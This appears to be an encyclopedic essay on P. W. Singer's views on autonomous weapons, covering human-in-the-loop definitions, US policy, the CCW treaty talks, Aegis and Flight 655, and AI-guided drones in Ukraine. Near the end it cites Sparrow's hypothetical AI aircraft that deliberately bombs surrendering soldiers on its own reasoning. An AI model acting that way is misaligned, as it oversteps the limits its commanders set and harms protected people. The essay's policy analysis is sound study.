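# P. W. Singer on autonomous weapons and the campaign to ban them

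## Who P. W. Singer is and what the dispute over autonomous weapons is about

Peter Warren Singer is an American political scientist who writes about technology and war, and has covered armed robots since his 2009 book *Wired for War*. (He is not the Australian philosopher Peter Singer.) He holds that humans have been playing a shrinking role in the decision to fire for decades, that weapons which pick their own targets are coming or already here, and that the remaining task is to keep people accountable for them. Much of this view appears in the headlines of two articles listed on his website, *Humans Can't Escape Killer Robots, but Humans Can Be Held Accountable* (Vice News, 2016) and *Humans must be held responsible for decisions AI weapons make* (the Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun, 2024).

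Many governments, a coalition of non-governmental organisations and thousands of AI researchers want a treaty that would forbid at least some of these weapons before armies come to depend on them. The governments best able to build the weapons have mostly resisted.

### Singer's career and interests

Singer earned his doctorate at Harvard and made his name at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, with two books about fighters who did not fit the usual picture of a soldier. *Corporate Warriors* (2003) was about private military companies, and in it he worried about what the profit motive in war does to law and democracy. *Children at War* (2005) was about child soldiers. Robots were a natural next subject because, like contractors and child soldiers, they let someone fight a war without sending adult citizens in uniform and make it harder to say who is responsible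 for a killing. *Wired for War*, his account of how robots were changing the fighting and the decisions behind it, became a bestseller, and the US Navy and the Royal Air Force put it on their professional reading lists.

He became the founding director of a Brookings centre on security and intelligence. In 2014 he moved to New America, another Washington think tank, where he is now a strategist. He also teaches at Arizona State University. With the writer August Cole he has published two thrillers based on real research, *Ghost Fleet* (2015), about a war between the United States, China and Russia, and *Burn-In* (2020), in which an FBI agent field-tests a police robot. The novels grew into a company, Useful Fiction, which specialises in "strategic narrative". Singer is its founder and managing partner, and he lists pieces for US Special Operations Command, the Marine Corps' special operators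 and the Australian military among his work of this kind.

Singer has ties to the institutions he writes about. By his own account, he has consulted for the US military, the intelligence agencies and the FBI, coordinated the defence policy task force of Barack Obama's presidential campaign, and served on advisory boards for the National Security Agency and, on unmanned vessels, for NATO. He also lists three companies he has advised, without giving dates or fees: SITE 525, Zignal and Skydio. Skydio is the most relevant here because it makes small drones that largely fly themselves, which the US Army buys for reconnaissance.

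Singer's clients include armed forces, which gives him an obvious reason to treat armed autonomy as something to manage rather than forbid. His tie to Skydio cannot explain where his view came from, since the company's founders started it in 2014, five years after *Wired for War*. His military ties are harder to set aside. They give him access to the people who buy and use these systems, but they are also a reason to check his sense of what is inevitable against the views of people who have no such clients.

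### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Diplomats call it a lethal autonomous weapon system, and campaigners call it a killer robot. A drone whose pilot fires its missiles by remote control from Nevada is unmanned but not autonomous.

People in the field sort weapons by where the human stands relative to the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to fire, and firing. Suppose, for example, that an army unit sends a small armed drone to a road junction behind enemy lines to destroy mobile rocket launchers. Onboard software compares the camera's picture with stored images of launchers and finds a match under some trees.

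With a human in the loop, the drone circles and sends back the picture. An operator studies it, decides the object is a launcher and not a logging truck, and approves the shot. If she does nothing, or the enemy jams her radio link, the drone does not fire.

With a human on the loop, the operator sees the same picture with a fifteen-second countdown. She can stop the attack until the count runs out, but if she does nothing, the drone fires, whereas before it would not have. If the link fails, what the drone does depends on a setting somebody chose long before the flight. If it was set to carry on, jamming the link leaves her no way to stop the attack.

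With the human out of the loop, a commander marks an area on a map before launch, sets a time window and picks "rocket launcher" from a list of target types. After launch, nobody can approve or stop an attack. If the software mistakes the logging truck for a launcher, the driver dies. People still chose the place, time and kind of target, but they did so without seeing what was under the trees.

Under the definition above, the drone with the countdown and the drone that nobody can recall are autonomous weapons, but the drone that waits for approval is not. The US Defense Department draws the same line in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, whose definition includes systems that a human supervises and can override.

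Other parts of the definition are less settled. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that watches over the laws of war, describes autonomous weapons in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* as weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. Read literally, that includes landmines, which go off under whoever steps on them. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) explicitly excludes mines from its scope.

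Whether such weapons are already in use depends partly on how they are defined. The ICRC calls them a reality that is spreading fast. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, more cautiously reports that activists say drones able to strike on their own have appeared in some conflicts, but widespread rollout has not happened. Singer's phrase "coming or already here" covers both accounts, so it is safe but a little imprecise.

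### Control or judgment

A person can be in the loop without doing anything useful there, and the phrase "meaningful human control" is meant to address this problem. Article 36, a small British group named after the treaty article that obliges states to check whether new weapons are lawful, introduced the phrase to the debate in 2013. The group argued that almost everyone objects to a machine that applies force with no human control at all, and that a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts her, with no real grasp of what she is attacking, is not in control either. Meaningful control requires a weapon whose behaviour the user can predict, enough information about the target and its surroundings, time to act on that information, and someone who will answer for the result.

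For the drone at the junction, having a human in the loop does not settle whether the standard is met. An operator who approves eighty blurred pictures an hour is in the loop but may still fail the standard. A commander who sends the drone out with no way to recall it might come closer to meeting the standard if the target area were a patch of open sea with only warships in it, though many campaigners would reject even that.

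The American standard, Directive 3000.09, instead requires the Department of Defense to design its weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The wording is nearly identical in *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) and the 2023 revision. American diplomats have explained in Geneva that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right level varies with the weapon and the setting, and that judgment does not require manual control. A commander can exercise it by deciding where, when and why to use the weapon. Under this interpretation, the drone with no recall could meet the standard if the commander chose the area and time carefully and the weapon had done well in realistic tests.

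The directive sets testing requirements and, for some kinds of autonomous weapon, requires an extra review by senior officials before development and again before fielding. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each shot, though it is often misread that way. Human Rights Watch (2023), the New York group that helped found the campaign against these weapons, complained that the revision missed a chance to clarify what "human judgment" requires. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that the directive applies only to the Defense Department, so it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or the police and border forces.

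"Meaningful" is hardly more precise than "appropriate", and two governments could agree to either word and mean different things by it. The dispute is over what the word applies to. Article 36's wording sets a condition that an attack must meet, which suggests that there are weapons a state may not use at all. The Pentagon's wording applies to a weapon's design and lets the department decide when the weapon meets the condition.

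### From the campaign's launch to the 2023 directive

The public argument began in November 2012, when Human Rights Watch called for a ban on autonomous weapons and, in the same week, the Pentagon issued the first version of its directive on them. In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London to press for a treaty.

Governments took up the subject that autumn under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), an existing treaty restricting weapons that are indiscriminate or cause needless suffering. Its members told their chairperson to hold an informal meeting of experts, and Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records three such meetings in Geneva, in 2014, 2015 and 2016.

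In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from technology, released an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Thousands of people who worked in AI and robotics signed it, as did Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The signatories expected autonomous weapons to be feasible within years, not decades. Their main worry was that if a major military power pressed ahead, every serious army would end up making the weapons, and they would soon reach terrorists and dictators through the black market. The signatories expected them to spread this way because, unlike nuclear bombs, they would need no rare materials and so would become cheap. Chemists and biologists had backed the bans on chemical and biological weapons, and AI researchers also did not want others to tarnish their field by building weapons with it.

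The letter called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", a narrower request than the headlines about killer robots suggested. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from Article 36, and the word "offensive" left room for defensive systems. The letter also exempted cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones for which humans make all the targeting decisions.

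In 2016 the CCW's members replaced the informal meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts. Three years later they endorsed eleven nonbinding guiding principles. One holds that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, which closely matches Singer's view.

The Pentagon reissued its directive in January 2023. An unnamed official quoted by the Department of Defense called the update "a clarification, not a major change". That description is fair, because the update spelled out which weapons need the senior review, tied systems that use AI to the department's ethical principles, and left the central clause alone. According to the official record, United Nations (2025), the CCW's members gave their expert group a new task in November 2023. The group was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus,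 without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be, so diplomats could draft the contents of a treaty without having agreed to adopt one.

### Where the treaty talks stand in December 2026

Support for a treaty grew while the experts drafted. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported. By the spring of 2026, the draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", as quoted by ThePrint. The phrase includes both the American term, "judgment", and the campaigners' term, "control", so each camp can emphasise its own. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. By then, Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, a majority.

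The CCW decides by consensus, so any one member can block a text. This rule mattered at the convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed to open negotiations. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules on a short timetable, according to the Agence France-Presse report in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

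Løvold (2026) gives the fullest account of the last hours in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. His publisher, Lex International, campaigns for international law and wanted a treaty, but the news agencies describe the same outcome. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. During Friday night the protocol was reduced to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text still called for negotiating an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and both were gone by half past three. The members adopted a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with 2028 as the target date.

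The change of verb matters because a mandate to negotiate a protocol commits states to drafting law, whereas an instrument that they only elaborate could become a political declaration. Still, the members had moved a little, since their 2023 mandate covered only the elements of an instrument and the new one covers the instrument itself. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" but granted that others would see the glass as half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Max Tegmark, a founder of the institute behind the 2015 letter, said that states had settled for talking about the issue "for the 14th year".

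As of December 2026, there is no treaty on autonomous weapons and no agreed mandate to negotiate a binding one. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who leaves office at the end of the year, had set 2026 as the deadline for states to agree on a legally binding instrument, and they will miss it. The general laws of war still apply to these weapons. The Geneva talks will continue for up to two more years, and Russia and the United States can each veto any outcome. Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW.

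## How humans lose control of weapons by small steps

Diplomats in Geneva are arguing over how to write human control into law. Singer (2009) thought that armed forces had already given much of that control away. His essay *In the Loop?*, based on his research for *Wired for War*, explained why he did not believe the officers and officials who kept promising that there would always be a human in the loop.

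### Aegis, Flight 655 and the unused veto

His main example is Aegis, the computer system that has defended US Navy ships against missiles and aircraft since the 1980s. It has four modes. In Semi-Automatic, the crew works with the system to judge what to shoot and when. In Automatic Special, the crew sets priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer decides how to carry them out. In Automatic, the crew still receives the data, but the system works without them. In Casualty, the system does whatever it calculates will keep the ship from being hit. The crew can override Aegis in every mode, so in principle a human always has final control.

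On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was patrolling the Persian Gulf with Aegis in Semi-Automatic, its least autonomous mode. The ship's radar picked up Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus holding a steady course and speed and broadcasting signals that marked it as civilian. The Navy had designed Aegis to fight Soviet bombers over the open North Atlantic, not for skies full of airliners. By Singer's account, Aegis gave the Airbus an icon that made it look like an Iranian F-14, a fighter half its size. None of the 18 sailors and officers in the command crew challenged the computer. They authorised the shot and killed all 290 people on board, 66 of them children.

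Singer writes that the crew did not need permission from more senior officers in the fleet, as any other ship would have, because the Navy trusted an Aegis ship more than one that relied on people. That trust had removed one human check before the other one failed.

Singer saw a similar pattern in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot missile batteries classified two friendly aircraft as Iraqi rockets and shot them down. The crews had only seconds to decide. In both cases, he concluded, the human in the loop had only a veto, and did not use it because the computer seemed quicker and wiser. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over contrary evidence. This bias weakens the veto, which is useful only if someone disagrees with the machine, and a crew with a few seconds has little time to find reasons to disagree.

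The Navy's own investigation of Flight 655, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, put more weight on crew error. The investigators found that Aegis had worked as designed and had recorded the airliner climbing, while men in the ship's combat centre reported it descending towards them. They attributed the misreading largely to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack. On this account the crew misread correct data, which is nearly the reverse of automation bias.

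The Navy had an obvious interest in clearing an expensive weapon system of blame, but Singer agrees that the hard data showed a civilian plane. The accounts differ over whether the computer or the crew misidentified it as a fighter. If the Navy is right, Flight 655 is poor evidence that people defer to machines, and a supporter of autonomy could even cite it as a reason to take such decisions away from frightened people. Patriot is better evidence of automation bias, because the system's classification was wrong and the crews accepted it. But Singer's attack on the promise needs only the narrower point that 18 people in the loop did not save the airliner.

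### Why the loop keeps widening

Singer expected several pressures on armies to reduce the human role further. The vaguest is the wish for better machines. Armies want robots that can learn and react without getting too creative, but Robert Epstein, a psychologist and AI expert whom Singer interviewed, doubted that anyone could limit a robot once it was really capable. The wish for better machines explains why robots will become able to choose targets, but not why a general would let them.

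Staffing is a more concrete pressure to reduce human control. A robot that needs its own full-time operator saves no personnel, so each person has to supervise several. The Army's Future Combat Systems programme, since cancelled, planned for two people to supervise ten ground robots, which would still need human permission to fire. An operator who divided her attention evenly among five robots could give each one twelve seconds of every minute.

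Yet operators struggled with far less. Singer reports that going from one drone to two cut their performance by an average of 50%, even though nobody was shooting at them. If each drone did its job half as well, the pair achieved no more than one drone had alone. A NATO study he quotes called the goal of one operator controlling several vehicles "at best, very ambitious, and, at worst, improbable to achieve". An army in this position can hire more operators and lose the saving, or let the robots do more by themselves.

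Singer does not name the study behind the 50% figure or explain how it measured performance. The figure also concerns controlling drones, not approving shots. Software that takes over the flying can relieve an operator without choosing anyone to kill, so the staffing problem does not necessarily lead to autonomous weapons. But it does weaken the human check, because when one of five robots requests permission to fire, the operator was probably watching another one and has to rely on what the machine shows her. The Army was still working on the problem years later. The Fox News article *Army tests robot force attack on enemy tank ditch, minefield* described an exercise with ten unmanned and six manned vehicles, held partly to learn whether soldiers could control four or six autonomous vehicles.

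Enemy jamming adds another pressure, because it stops any robot that has to wait for approval, like the drone at the road junction, from firing. Officers told Singer that they disliked taking humans out of the loop but would need a backup plan for a robot that had lost contact.

Even when the link works, the operator may be too slow. The C-RAM gun system, which American forces deployed in Iraq and Afghanistan, shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells without a human command. Several robot makers had added "counter-sniper" devices that automatically find anyone who shoots and point a laser at him. If a human has to decide whether to fire, the sniper may get away. A US officer told Singer that a machine able to hit a man with a laser could just as easily hit him with a bullet.

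People also object less when a robot fires back than when it fires first. Noah Shachtman, who edited *Wired* magazine's military reporting, called this the difference between "the counterpunch" and "the punch". Gordon Johnson of the US Joint Forces Command liked the idea that anyone who shot at American troops would be dead before he could drop his weapon and run. Firing back seems acceptable because the shooter has apparently shown himself to be an enemy, but a robot that fired back at every gunshot would also fire at a policeman who had used his gun.

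Singer calls the result a "slippery slope", and the backup plan for lost contact is an example. To fight on without its operator, a robot needs software that can pick targets and permission to use it. Engineers therefore have to build a fully autonomous weapon, and only a setting limits its autonomy to emergencies. The sniper-finding laser is similar because aiming is the difficult part and adding a gun is easy. People also become less careful as the robots succeed. John Tirpak, the editor of *Air Force Magazine*, expected that "machines will be trusted" once they had a record of finding the right targets. And once officers allow one exception to the rule that humans must always approve a shot, they only have to show that the next exception is as reasonable as the last.

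Singer found signs that the Pentagon was already moving toward autonomous weapons. In 2004 Army researchers reported that armed ground robots with a "quickdraw" response did much better than unarmed ones that had to call for fire from elsewhere. In 2006 a working group in the Defense Secretary's office discussed letting autonomous systems destroy hostile weapons but not suspected combatants, which Singer took to mean that they could shoot at a jeep but not at the people in it. A year later the Army asked for proposals for a system that could attack with no human intervention. This work shows officials exploring what they said would never happen, though Singer does not name a fielded weapon that came out of it.

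### Automatic functions, chosen targets and the word "inevitable"

Singer traces the trend back to the Second World War, when the Norden bombsight calculated when a B-17 should drop its bombs. In the 1991 Gulf War, the navigation computer of a B-52 opened the bomb bay doors by itself. In both cases people had already chosen the target, and the machine handled the timing. C-RAM chooses its own targets, but they are shells in flight. The counter-sniper gun would be a much bigger step because it would choose people as targets. By treating all of these as one trend, Singer makes the loss of control look longer and more gradual than it was. Someone who cares about who decides to kill could accept the bombsight and C-RAM and still oppose the gun.

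A good reply to this objection, which Singer does not quite make, is that assisting a decision and making it are hard to separate in practice. The Patriot crews formally decided to fire, but the computer had already labelled their target a rocket. *Robots at War* (2009), a post on the machine ethics blog Moral Machines, agreed with Singer that talk of humans in the loop did not match the growing autonomy of armed robots.

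Critics might also accuse Singer of fatalism. He writes that autonomous armed robots "are coming to war" because they "simply make too much sense to the people that matter". His essay ends with the word "inevitable", quoted from a special operations officer who said the prospect terrified him, and Singer does not argue with him. Thomas Adams, a retired Army colonel, also told Singer that people probably could not avoid weapons too fast and too numerous for humans to direct. Singer (2009), in *Wired for War*, a talk about the book at the Carnegie Council in New York, said "It is coming" after mentioning four Pentagon research projects on armed autonomy.

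In the same talk, Singer said he was loath to make long-term projections and expected teams of humans and robots. He observed that lifts no longer have operators, but toll booths still have collectors, though nobody strictly needs them. In an op-ed published the same month, also titled *Wired for War* (2009), he wrote that machines would not replace human fighters "any time soon". So he predicted that autonomous weapons would arrive, but not that they would take over. He also based the prediction on what armies want, and governments can change what armies are allowed to have. His reasoning therefore leaves more room for rules than the word "inevitable" suggests, which matters for his later claim that a ban comes too late.

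### The 2025 forecast and the war in Ukraine

The one dated forecast in Singer's essay comes from a 2005 report by the Joint Forces Command, *Unmanned Effects: Taking the Human Out of the Loop*, which he cites for the view that autonomous robots on the battlefield "will be the norm within 20 years". AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics, described the same report more cautiously, saying that such robots "may be the norm rather than the exception by 2025". Even Gordon Johnson, who led the report's team and liked the idea of robots that fire back, said that the robots would not replace humans on the battlefield.

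Singer wrote about AI in current wars in a 2024 article, but the war in Ukraine in 2025 and 2026 is the best test of what he wrote in 2009. Both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. One early remedy was automatic lock-on, in which the pilot picks a target and the software keeps the drone on it if the signal fails. Kohanets, citing Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in electronic warfare, reported in *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss* that Russia had added lock-on to the Molniya, a fixed-wing attack drone. According to Meduza (2026), a Russian news site in exile, until recently machine vision was used on a large scale in attacks only to lock on to targets that a human had chosen.

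Russia's V2U drone went further. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS in April 2026, reports that Ukrainian examiners of captured V2Us found a computer powerful enough to run AI software but none of the communication parts that an operator would need. Observers in the field had seen the drones select targets independently and use visual markings to coordinate in groups. In July Beskrestnov told Radio NV that AI had spread from the Lancet drone to the V2U and then to the ordinary Molniya (NV, *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next*, 2026). He thought it would eventually reach the Shahed, Russia's long-range attack drone.

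This is close to the path Singer described, driven mainly by jamming. On 3 July 2026, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported that Russia had begun deploying the autonomous Molniya drone in large numbers. The Ukrainians had no link to jam, so they had to shoot it down with interceptor drones, according to *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (Euromaidan Press, 2026). Armies can also avoid jamming while keeping a pilot in control. Both sides fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed but limits their range.

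On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported on 24 August that AI had guided it. According to Meduza's summary of the evidence, the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals. The Molniyas that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and they carried Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, civilian modules that cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian experts read the unencrypted memory and found terrain images for navigation, as well as code that they said showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise.

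The investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to a specific petrol station, where the software would choose a target, such as propane tanks. The Insider reported in *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) that the drone failed to steer around a nearby building before it got that far. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

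Nearly all of this evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in publicising it. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own, but the reporters had photographed modules from two other drones, and their article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The missing antenna means that nobody could call the drone back, but it does not prove that the drone chose its target, because a drone can also fly to a stored location without detecting what is there. The code is the important evidence on that question, and the published accounts rely on Ukrainian experts for what it contains.

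News outlets differed in how much they claimed about the drones' autonomy. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, wrote that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. Tu.no's Norwegian headline, *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), attributed the claim of full AI control to Ukraine. Mathrubhumi, in *Nvidia-powered Russian AI drones can select targets without human control*, noted that people still appeared to set the mission, the route and the general target area, and that the software chose only the exact point of impact.

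Much of the disagreement is about what counts as the target. If it was the petrol station, a person chose it, and the Molniya was a cheap guided missile with good machine vision. If it was a propane tank, the software was to choose it without human approval, which makes the drone an autonomous weapon. The second description fits the reported design better, because the operator did not know which object the drone would hit. But the drone killed three people because it flew badly, not because it mistook them for something else. The strike therefore supports Singer on what happens when nobody can intervene, but is weaker evidence about how well software picks targets.

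Ukraine has been moving in the same direction. Its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that its forces were testing drones in Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests. Small Wars Journal (2026) relayed an unconfirmed claim about another test, near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Ten Ukrainian drones reportedly entered a "Terminator mode", cut their own communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers. If this happened, it came two years before the Zaporizhzhia strike, and the drones chose people as their targets.

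Sources can contradict each other even about a single drone model. *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Straits Times, described Ukraine's Hornet drones as fully AI-powered and striking "without human intervention". Modern Ghana's article on the same drone was titled *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, and it quoted a Ukrainian unit that credited its "strike UAV pilots".

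Other researchers doubted that full autonomy had arrived. An earlier CSIS study, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, called fully autonomous warfare an aspiration and found that human oversight remained critical in decisions to engage. Euromaidan Press, in *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, reached a similar conclusion from more than a dozen interviews. It defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that navigates, detects, selects and strikes without a pilot. The Molniya does all four, according to Ukraine's description of its design.

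The 2005 forecast was still wrong about the date, because drones that choose their own targets had not become normal by 2025, even though drones in general had. In *KI am Schlachtfeld*, Fuchs (November 2026) reported that both sides were using masses of drones that increasingly fly with the help of AI, which need not include choosing targets. The pressures Singer listed are stronger than they were in 2009, and McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that they will end human targeting completely. That had not happened by October 2026, when RBC-Ukraine, in *Рік до війни без людей?* (2026), asked experts whether war without people might be a year away.

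## Who answers for what an autonomous weapon does

Nobody could call back the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, but people had built it, written its software and sent it towards a petrol station. Singer has argued since 2009 that such people must answer for what a weapon does, even when the machine picks the target, but he has said much less about how a court would hold them responsible.

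### The F-16 pilot and three rules

In *Military Robots and the Laws of War*, Singer (2009) began with a case where blame was easy to assign. In 2002 an American F-16 pilot over Afghanistan saw flashing lights below, thought insurgents were shooting at him and dropped a 500-pound bomb without the permission he needed. The lights came from Canadian troops on a night exercise. The bomb killed four of them and wounded eight. The pilot blamed the fog of war, but the Air Force found him guilty of dereliction of duty.

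Singer then quoted a Navy officer who wondered what would have happened if an autonomous aircraft had dropped the bomb. The blame might fall on the civilians who wrote the faulty software, on the squadron's commander, on the more senior commander who authorised the aircraft's use, or on all of them. Military lawyers did not know, and Singer thought this was the main reason they worried about arming autonomous robots.

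The F-16 case makes the old system look better than it was, since punishment could be light even when everyone knew who had dropped the bomb. The Air Force dropped its initial manslaughter charges and settled the matter without a court martial, with a reprimand and a fine of less than $6,000.

Singer proposed three rules in case states went ahead with autonomous armed robots instead of banning them. First, robots should use only non-lethal weapons on their own, and a human should have to authorise any lethal shot, because nobody could guarantee that a robot would tell civilians from soldiers. Second, a robot's right to defend itself should be limited. The Pentagon had claimed that its drones could fire first at a radar that illuminated them, which Singer thought led down "a very dark pathway". Third, the people who make and use robots should be accountable for what the robots do. A programmer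 whose mistake destroys a village should face criminal prosecution, not a fine that his employer's insurer pays. A commander should answer for a violation if the programs he approved contributed to it, or if a reasonable person could have guessed that harm would follow.

If a human authorised every lethal shot, robots would not kill anyone autonomously and whoever authorised the shot would be the obvious one to blame, so the rule on accountability would add little. But Singer expected armies to take humans out of the loop, so in practice he was relying on the accountability rule.

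Singer wanted a clear record of who had authority at each stage, from the designer to the commander in the field. Investigators could use the record to decide whom to punish, and people who knew in advance that they would be responsible might take more care. The Pentagon has since moved in this direction, adopting five principles for military AI in 2020 that include keeping people responsible and making systems traceable. The U.S. Army's *Peter Singer at Army War College* reports that Singer cited these principles when he described the American military as forward-leaning on ethics and AI.

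*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a Defense Department institute in Hawaii, distinguishes traceability from accountability, because a record of what happened does not by itself hold anyone responsible. It also argues that human decisions in battle have always been opaque, because fear and poor memory shape them, and that AI systems can often leave better records. Investigators may therefore find it easier to reconstruct a machine's mistake than a soldier's, but accountability still requires someone to prosecute.

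### The ethical governor

In Bernard, Nikolova and Silverman's *Interview with Peter W. Singer* (2012), for the International Review of the Red Cross, Singer said that human input was moving away from the battle. With more autonomous weapons, people would make their decisions days, weeks or even years earlier, when programming the system. This makes blame harder to assign, because a programmer cannot see the place where the weapon will fire.

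He also thought that robots could save civilians. Soldiers who burst into a room have a fraction of a second to decide whether a man is holding an AK-47 or a camera, and they may die if they get it wrong. A robot can wait, because if the man shoots first, the army loses only a machine. This benefit depends on Singer's own limit on self-defence, since a robot with a right to protect itself would not wait. It also does not require autonomy, because a remote-controlled robot can wait just as well while its operator takes a proper look from safety.

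Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted to let armed robots decide whether to fire. With Army funding, he designed an "ethical governor", software that would check each attack a robot proposed against the laws of war and its mission orders. The robot could fire only if its orders called for the attack and no rule forbade it. The governor would also estimate the harm to civilians and block the attack if that harm was too great.

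Arkin's case rested largely on how badly people behave in war. In a 2006 Army survey of American troops in Iraq, fewer than half the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. A robot would not seek revenge or fear for its life. Arkin expected it to commit fewer crimes than soldiers do, though not to be perfect. (A robot ethicist on *Killer Robots and the Future of War*, an episode of the podcast Brave New Planet, similarly predicted that robots would make fewer mistakes than soldiers.) Arkin also wanted people to stay responsible. His design included a component that would show the operator what he was taking responsibility for and require him to accept it before the mission.

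In the 2012 interview, Singer called the ethical governor "vapourware", meaning software that does not exist, though he did not mention Arkin. That was too harsh, since Arkin's team had published a design in 2009 and run a prototype in simulation. But the team assumed that the robot could already recognise what was around it, which was the hardest part. Singer's better argument was that the governor would not solve the problem even if it worked.

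In a 2009 essay, Singer imagined a robot with a checklist. The robot confirms that the target is a T-80 tank in an authorised zone, finds no friendly troops or civilians within 200 metres, and fires. In 2012 he described a real sniper in Somalia who had two women sitting in front of him and four children lying on top of him. The laws of war allow soldiers to attack a sniper, but not if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

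A programmer could program the robot never to fire when civilians are that close to a sniper, but then any gunman could keep killing by surrounding himself with children. She could instead allow a certain number of civilian deaths, but she would have to choose the number in an office, without knowing whether the sniper would be pinning down a platoon or only hitting a wall. Lawyers disagree about such cases, so the software can only apply the opinion of whoever wrote it. Arkin's governor would probably hold fire, which a robot can do because it need not protect itself. That protects the women and children but not the people the sniper is shooting at. The robot could also leave the decision to a human, but then the question would not be settled in software.

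Singer's other case was a hypothetical from a conversation with US Marines about a ground robot with a machine gun. He suggested that the best defence against it was a six-year-old with a can of spray paint. The robot would either kill a child armed with paint or let the child cover its cameras, which would make it useless. One marine proposed adding a Taser. Singer replied that the army would be paying for an expensive upgrade to beat a 50-cent can, and that a video of a robot tasering a six-year-old would still go viral. Here the governor could stop the robot from shooting and the army would still lose the use of it, because the enemy had planned around its rules.

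These cases are a good answer to anyone who thinks software will solve the ethics of war, but a weaker one to Arkin, who could reply that soldiers do not know what to do about the sniper either.

In the interview, from April 2012, Singer said that AI could not effectively distinguish an apple from a tomato, and that an 80-year-old woman in a wheelchair and a T-80 tank were both just zeros and ones to a computer. That remark is out of date. In the autumn of 2012, a neural network from the University of Toronto cut the error rate in the leading image recognition contest by about 40%, and software could soon tell fruit apart easily. Even a cheap attack drone like the Molniya now carries image recognition.

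Neural networks learn from examples, so nobody has to write a rule for every situation. Today's AI models could describe the scene with the sniper and give the legal arguments for and against firing. This weakens Singer's objection that the Geneva Conventions do not translate into yes-or-no rules. But training on examples makes his demand for accountability harder to meet, because when a trained system makes a mistake, there may be no faulty line of code to trace to a programmer.

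### The accountability gap

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, thinks the difficulty of assigning blame is a reason not to use autonomous weapons at all. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. To kill enemies when no one can be held responsible, he wrote, is to treat them "like vermin".

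Sparrow imagined an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, for reasons such as the burden of guarding prisoners. A human who did the same would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow thought it unfair to blame the programmers, who built the machine to make its own choices, or the commander, who could not have predicted this one. He saw no point in punishing the machine, because it cannot suffer. He compared such machines to child soldiers, the subject of one of Singer's books, who are too immature to be fully responsible for their actions but too independent for adults to control completely.

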